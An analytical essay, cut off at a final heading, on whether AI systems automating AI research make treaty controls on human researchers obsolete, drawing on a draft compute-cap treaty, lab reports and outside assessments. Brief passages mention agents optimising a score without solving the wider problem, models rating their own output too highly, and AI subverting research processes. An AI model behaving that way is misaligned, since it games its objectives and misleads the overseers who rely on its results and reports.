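# Whether automated AI research makes controls on human AI researchers obsolete

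## What are controls on AI researchers meant to achieve?

Controls on AI researchers limit or monitor how people who can build advanced AI systems use their knowledge. They include bans on some kinds of research, interviews with inspectors, tracking of who works for whom, secrecy obligations and limits on publication. They feature in proposals for an exclusive development regime, which either bans frontier AI development or reserves it for one approved project or coalition and stops everyone else. "Frontier" means at or near the level of the most capable systems in existence.

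Such a regime has to act on the inputs that make AI systems better, mainly compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Algorithms are the methods that determine how a model is structured, how it learns, and how the work is spread over thousands of chips. Data is what the model learns from. During training, the chips run the data through the model and keep adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, measures the scale of a training run. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it.

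Of the three inputs, compute is the easiest to police, because chips are physical and expensive, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. A cap on training compute is therefore the natural first rule for a regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the several regime designs considered here, puts such a cap first. It is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants a worldwide halt.

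The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs an advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no approval. Models that already exist when the agreement starts may receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) must sit in a monitored facility. The ban is strict by recent standards, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The numbers are provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text from If Anyone Builds It with the same FLOP limits, asks readers to treat its figures "only as guesses".

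### Why a cap on compute leaks

A cap limits how much computation a developer may use, but not how much capability the developer can get from it. Better methods and data let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from data.

If a capability takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, it is right at the ban's threshold. Once it takes less than 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much, a developer can train it without telling anyone. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, reaching that point takes log 100 / log *r* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, which gives about 4.2 years. Barnett quotes estimates from 3 to 60, and a factor of 60 gives about 1.1 years.

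The draft treaty allows its technical body to lower the thresholds, but the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall with them. If that limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would go from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would cover home computers a year or two later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

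They also worry about two kinds of surprise. A steady 3× improvement each year at least gives warning that the thresholds are becoming less effective, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own. A different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips from the start.

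How quickly these controls lose their effect is very uncertain. The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 could take between two and a half and eight years. The 2024 study also covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns general patterns, and leaves out later refinement.

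The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of score levels on a composite benchmark, Aaron Scher identified the models that had set a new low for training compute and measured how quickly that low fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was about 60× a year and the median was 16×. Results for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models with wastefully large training runs were driving the result, but conceded the point after Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44× with the same median. The estimate is still open to the objections that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks and that "reasoning" models move some of the compute from training to inference. Scher himself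 expects 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

This rate measures how quickly others can cheaply reach a capability that somebody has already reached at great expense. Some of the speed comes from using the stronger model to write training data for the weaker one. It is therefore the right rate for estimating how soon a small cluster could reproduce an existing model. It is probably too fast for capabilities nobody has built yet, since there is no stronger model to learn from, and a halt is mainly meant to prevent those capabilities.

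*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, falls between the two. Its best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The error bars on the published estimates it collects run from about 1.1× to 300×. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is near the low end, with an estimate of about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.

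| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 9.8 years |
| 3× | Rate in the MIRI draft | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 years |
| 16× | MIRI catch-up analysis, median | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI catch-up analysis, weighted mean | 1.1 years |

A more basic objection to this arithmetic is that a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress by itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small language models to measure each one's effect. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×. At small scale they could account for less than 100×, even after adding figures from other studies. Most of the remainder seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training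 runs: the move from an older design to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from growth in compute, and freezing compute would slow research somewhat even without separate controls on researchers.

It is hard to say how large that part is. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions rest on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. In the same post, Epoch AI observes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. So the cap may well last longer than the 3× rate suggests. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could run for decades, and even at 1.6× a year the gap between their two thresholds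 closes in under ten years. At any of these rates, a cap on compute works for only a limited period, and a regime has to slow the research too if it is to extend that period.

### What the draft asks of researchers

Article VIII of the draft defines restricted research to cover methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computation needed. It also covers methods for spreading training across many small sites, which would let a developer stay outside monitored facilities, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

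A Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may go ahead, but governments must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned research may not be done at all, and states must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, and the change can last up to thirty days before the United States and China have to agree to it.

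Under Article IX, each country names an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what the limits are and imposes penalties heavy enough to deter violations. The agency also runs a secure channel for people who find a forbidden result by accident. The draft lists three possible ways for countries to check on each other: interviewing people who used to work on restricted topics or now work close to them, monitoring those people's employment, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

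These controls have precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private hands, although no court has settled whether this is constitutional. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors. Even so, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

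Controls target researchers, rather than only forbidden experiments, largely because the experiments can be too small for inspectors to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Around half of them took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, which is half the size of cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes many more chips and is easier to notice, but during the early work the people may be easier to find than the machines. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing that they had gone.

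Deterrence matters as much as detection. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, and investors want to avoid prison and fines. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. It depends heavily on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

### How many people would it have to watch?

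All of this is practical only if few people can advance the frontier of AI. No state could interview every programmer, but Scher and colleagues say the relevant group is likely only thousands or tens of thousands of people. They give several estimates, from the narrowest group to the broadest.

The estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies starts from the contributor lists that six developers published with their models: 1,135 names for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. These add up to 2,708. The rest of the estimate allows for Anthropic and xAI, which publish no comparable lists, and for people of the same calibre who may work at other firms. In a talk a few months earlier, Scher had put the number at 1,000 or 2,000.

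They think a much smaller number of people within that group, probably hundreds, are critical. Their source is an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That is one executive's view of who could lead an expensive project, and an inspector couldn't use it to decide which names belong on the list.

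In the wider field, attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000, though the draft doesn't explain how this figure was derived. The main chip and chip-equipment companies employ around a million people, according to their published headcounts, but only a fraction do relevant technical work. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic AI skills: the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million students have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

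These numbers are rough, and the inner ones go out of date quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of about 23 percent a year in research and engineering staff across the sector, and roughly 140 percent a year in headcount at AI laboratories since ChatGPT appeared. At the second rate, 5,000 people become 12,000 in a year. Three of the six contributor lists name fewer than 200 people, so a regime might have to track thousands of people to stop a project that needs only a couple of hundred.

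Still, two large states could manage a list of 5,000 or even 50,000 names. In the talk, Scher gave this as the main reason for optimism about verifying a research ban, as long as the researchers to worry about are mainly humans and not AIs. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be "far less effective" once AI systems can automate the work. Scher, writing in 2026, thinks AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A program is easy to copy and has no employment record, so it is unclear how a regime that depends on knowing a few thousand people would work when the researcher can be a program.

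## How much AI research can AI systems now do without people?

At the leading AI companies, AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people choose what to work on and judge the results. These systems are agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the output and work for hours without new instructions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own use of agents, OpenAI sorts the tasks its researchers delegate into six research phases drawn up by Epoch AI.

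| Phase | What it covers | How far automation had gone by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue and fund | People do nearly all of it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Agents can match experts when someone else sets the problem and the score |
| Build | Code and datasets | AI writes most of the code; people direct and review |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Agents watch over training runs well, but often need help with longer jobs |
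| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Agents find faults quickly and are worse at telling which findings matter |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Agents write reports and answer technical questions; hardly anyone has measured how well |

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which hold the data. They also benefit from appearing close to automating research, so it matters what each figure measures.

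### Building and running experiments

In mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

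These figures measure effort and are weak evidence of results. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as three extra researchers. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who maintain its infrastructure.

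For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier read agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November figures, which count only tasks that agents finished without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

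Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably hold back those they expect an agent to fail, which inflates the agents' success rates. But they also delegate harder work than they did in January, which lowers the rates. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

Even at face value, a 46 percent success rate is far too low for agents to complete a project without people, because a project is a chain of tasks. If each step had an independent 46 percent chance of success, agents would get through five steps in a row about 2 percent of the time. The real figure may be much higher, because agents can retry and failures probably cluster in the hardest steps. But in the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

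AI agents already give some of the routine help that researchers used to give each other. OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar account in June. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

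Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has written about how much faster research would have to be to explain that much code. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project still needs the same mix of code and other work. Even if coding took no time, they would have only twice as much time for everything else, so they could at most double their output, including code. In general, if coding took a share *s* of their time, their output could grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). To produce eight times as much code, they must have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding beforehand.

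That seems unlikely for most researchers. So either they have found ways to use code in place of other work, or they now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Anthropic gives an example of the second. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. The fixes are useful, but they don't speed up research in proportion to their number.

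Staff surveys don't settle how much AI research AI systems can do without people. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the results were little help in judging the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

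A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model avoids some of these problems. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is a real research skill, and the models are now far better at it than people, but the test suits them unusually well. The goal never changes and every attempt gets an exact score within minutes or hours, so an agent can keep trying without having to judge whether the goal is a good one.

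AI performance is harder to measure on less well-defined problems. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's engineers' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, which would have taken an engineer two or three days. But the reported success rate may be too high, because another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and a model may overrate work like its own.

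### Designing experiments and interpreting results

Anthropic's most striking result on design comes from an AI safety project on weak-to-strong supervision, which asked whether a weaker model can train a stronger one well. Researchers score a method by the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or around $22 an hour.

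This comparison doesn't match effort, since two people working for a week put in about 80 hours. It does show agents working on an open problem through many rounds of design and analysis. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. A method can score well on the test without solving the wider problem, and an agent that sees only the score has no reason to notice this.

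*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure the skill of choosing experiments separately from the skill of coding them. Choosing well is part of research taste, the ability to judge which problems, experiments and results deserve effort. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The model under test has 40 hours of chip time to get the best score it can on each of eight problems, which include selecting training data and refining a trained model.

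The study recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After being paid to read up on the field, at least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt set the standard for that problem. A model's multiplier is the computing time used in that attempt divided by the computing time the model needs to match its result. If the expert used 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

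Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the experts at these tasks, but perhaps only slightly. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, scored 1.7, with an interval that includes parity with the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

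Final scores have improved more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the end results, ignoring computing time, they found that models had improved at a constant rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner than earlier ones, but the quality of their final answers has not risen as sharply.

The experiments in this test used one H100, a sixteenth of what the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, so a regime that relies on finding large clusters could miss them. That figure excludes the chips that ran the AI models doing the research, which a covert project would also need. The test also used problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which a laboratory lacks when deciding whether to risk a months-long training run on a new method.

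Anthropic has also studied judgement in ordinary research work. In sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and later corrected it. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

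Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages do not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. They are more useful for comparing one model with another. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

*rTaste* (2026) found clearer limits. Agents read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and predicted the results. They were less good at judging their own proposals. On average, a research team made up of copies of one model did not produce measurably better proposals than the same model working as a single researcher. Replacing a laboratory with more copies of one model could therefore increase the number of experiments, but the copies may all share the same poor judgment about which ones to run.

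### Has research become faster?

If agents do this much of the work, AI progress should be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside investigation of whether it is. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining data on staffing, computing and unreleased models.

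METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, measured by a composite of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

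*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the trend includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust, though METR took no payment from Anthropic.

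In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have put a lot of effort into training models on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

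Google DeepMind gave a more sceptical account in October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

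Both could be right if the newest models help more than those the October report covered. But the report rests on a measured trend and the later comment is one executive's judgement, so the report deserves more weight for the period they both cover. The report also shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without getting noticeably faster.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and leave out the practical obstacles to using AI in a real organisation. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how research spending is split between labour and capital such as computing. They also propose running controlled trials that compare people with AI, and recording cases in which AI systems subvert the research process.

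Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. The split between spending on salaries and on computing would be especially useful for deciding how much to rely on researcher controls, since a steady shift towards computing would suggest that people are becoming less important to progress. OpenAI's November report covers similar topics in its sections on agent use relative to labour costs and on researchers' time.

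### How soon could AI do the rest?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it may miss that date or choose to delay. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning about the dangers at the same time and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

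Extrapolations from recent data give similar or earlier dates. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. In Anthropic's figures, it rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Three more doublings would bring it to 96 hours by March 2027, more than two weeks of full-time work. Benjamin Todd projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

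When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for AI that far exceeds human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that their eight tasks represent frontier research and that a three-month doubling time will last.

All of these projections extend trends measured mainly on work with clear answers. If the last part of research to be automated lacks such answers, the trends are weak evidence of when AI will do it. But recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

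### Which tasks still need people?

Deciding what to work on is the clearest example of research work that people still do. At OpenAI, people set priorities and decide whether to scale up or stop a project, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of four frontier laboratories that found no sign of agents choosing the research programme or allocating money at any of them.

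That is evidence about what companies allow, which may differ from what the models could do. A company has reasons to have people make such decisions even if a model would choose about as well: the sums are large, someone has to answer for the outcome, and safety rules may require it. A covert project might have fewer scruples about letting a model decide. Tests of ability are therefore more relevant to a regime, but few exist.

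METR gave models a task without an answer key for its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task without an answer key.

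Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six recent models it tested met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that would have to supervise itself and a reason to be careful with the Anthropic figures that depend on Claude as the judge. Still, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against the staff standard, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

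Anthropic agrees that people's remaining advantage is taste, but doubts that this will slow progress much. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that. Even if they never develop taste, a few people could direct far more research than before. Models may also acquire taste eventually, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

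The first part of this argument is stronger because it doesn't require the models' judgement to improve further. But it depends on how often incremental research requires a choice that agents get wrong. Tests with a fixed score, such as the weak-to-strong project, can't measure this frequency, because people made the most important choices before the agents began. OpenAI's record of interventions suggests that such choices still come up often, even within a single day's work.

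People clearly direct frontier research today, but it is much less certain that they have to. A project with no researchers would need agents to get from a first idea to a finished frontier model without human help, and none of these studies followed agents through that whole process. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a small group with good judgement can now hand over much of the coding and experimentation that used to take a large team. Many of the 5,000 technical staff on the MIRI draft's list mainly did that kind of work.

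## Does frontier know-how reside in people, in models or in compute?

Controls on researchers work best when the knowledge needed to advance AI is in people's heads, because a regime can then track the knowledge by tracking the people. But a laboratory also keeps know-how in its papers, code, experiment logs and model weights. Computing power can partly substitute for know-how, since an outsider with enough chips can repeat the search and rediscover what the laboratory learned.

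| Carrier | Cost of copying | Ease of detecting a leak | Usual route of leakage | Can a leak be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's tacit knowledge | High: months or years of working together | Fairly easy: colleagues notice when someone goes | Staff change jobs or found a competitor | Partly: a state can bar someone from the work, and unused skills fade |
| Written records | Almost nothing | Hard, unless someone publishes them | Publication, departing staff, hacking | No |
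| Weights | Almost nothing for the file, though running it takes chips | Hard once a copy is outside | Open release or theft | No |
| Compute to find things out again | High: every newcomer pays in full | Easy for a large cluster, hard for a few chips | Nothing leaks; someone repeats the work | Inspectors can seize the chips but not the finding |

Interviews and employment monitoring mainly detect knowledge that people carry with them. They become less effective if automation moves know-how into files or makes it easy to rediscover.

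### What people know but cannot write down

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Polanyi's classic 1966 account of tacit knowledge. People can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but usually can't say how they do it. A police witness can put together a likeness from drawings of noses and mouths, but only by matching each one against a remembered face they could not have described. In Polanyi's phrase, "we can know more than we can tell". He thought that a skill nobody can fully specify has to pass from master to apprentice by example.

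In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. He later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because it is secret or because nobody realised that others needed it. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the balance needed to ride a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes only from belonging to a community, like a sense of what its members will find convincing.

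Much of the tacit knowledge in AI research is probably relational, meaning that people could write it down but haven't. For example, an engineer may remember which setting made a training run collapse but never have recorded it because nobody asked. Bodily skill hardly matters when the experiments are programs. Research taste is closer to collective knowledge, since it includes knowing which results other researchers will trust and which questions they will think worth a month's work.

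Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that states could lose the ability if their designers retired without training successors. If AI research were like that, a long ban would gradually become easier to enforce as this knowledge was lost.

Published AI research leaves a lot out. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. To build the test, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues needed to know how much computing each experiment took, but they could take the figure directly from the paper in only 20 cases. *RECLAIM* also cites an earlier effort by Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. That is nearly two-thirds, and some of the other papers may have been wrong. So a skilled outsider can often fill the gaps in a paper without meeting the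 people who wrote it.

### How much of the frontier is secret technique?

If frontier companies owed their lead to private know-how, their models should do much better than other companies' models that used the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, using this regression:

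log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which gives more weight to gains near 0 and 1. The period term covers methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute and date, and the remainder is specific to each model.

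Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to about 69 percent. A developer effect of size *e* is therefore equivalent to using 10^(*e*/0.79) times as much compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.41 relative to small developers, so its models scored as well as small developers' models would with about 61 times as much compute.

At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent. The best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Methods shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5 over the same period, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects contributed a factor of only a little over 2.

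Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues put the developers' share at 14 to 18 percent in their summary, but it reaches 34 percent in some narrower samples. Almost half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models.

The efficiency gaps are largest among small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Staff and secrets can't differ that much from one model to the next, so a good part of the variation must come from what each model was for and how well its training happened to go.

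For the same reason, a developer effect is a poor measure of what a company's people know. It also includes the company's datasets, its code and its teacher models, which are larger models that produce training material for smaller ones. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the most efficient model in the 50-fold comparison, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron is too small to include training the larger model, so some of what looks like clever technique is compute spent on that model. Anyone who obtained the larger model could get much of the same advantage without hiring Nvidia's engineers.

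The study may also understate what people contribute at the frontier, because it includes only finished models. A team that had thousands of chips but couldn't keep a training run on them from failing would not appear in the data, so the regression can't measure how much skill it takes to use that much compute at all. The developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also very imprecise, with standard errors almost as large as the effects.

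The data are also old, ending in March 2025, and they leave out reasoning models. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, though compute still dominates without them. But when Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, frontier progress looked less dependent on compute, so technique may matter more today than it did in their sample.

For a regime that caps compute, the results for small models matter more than the headline result. Compute determines who leads an open race, where everyone can buy as many chips as they can afford. But a covert project would have to stay small, and technique and good teacher models make the most difference for small models. A 61-fold advantage would cover most of the hundredfold gap between the draft treaty's reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP and its ban at 10^24. A cap on compute therefore makes secrets more valuable, whether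 people or models hold them.

### From heads to files

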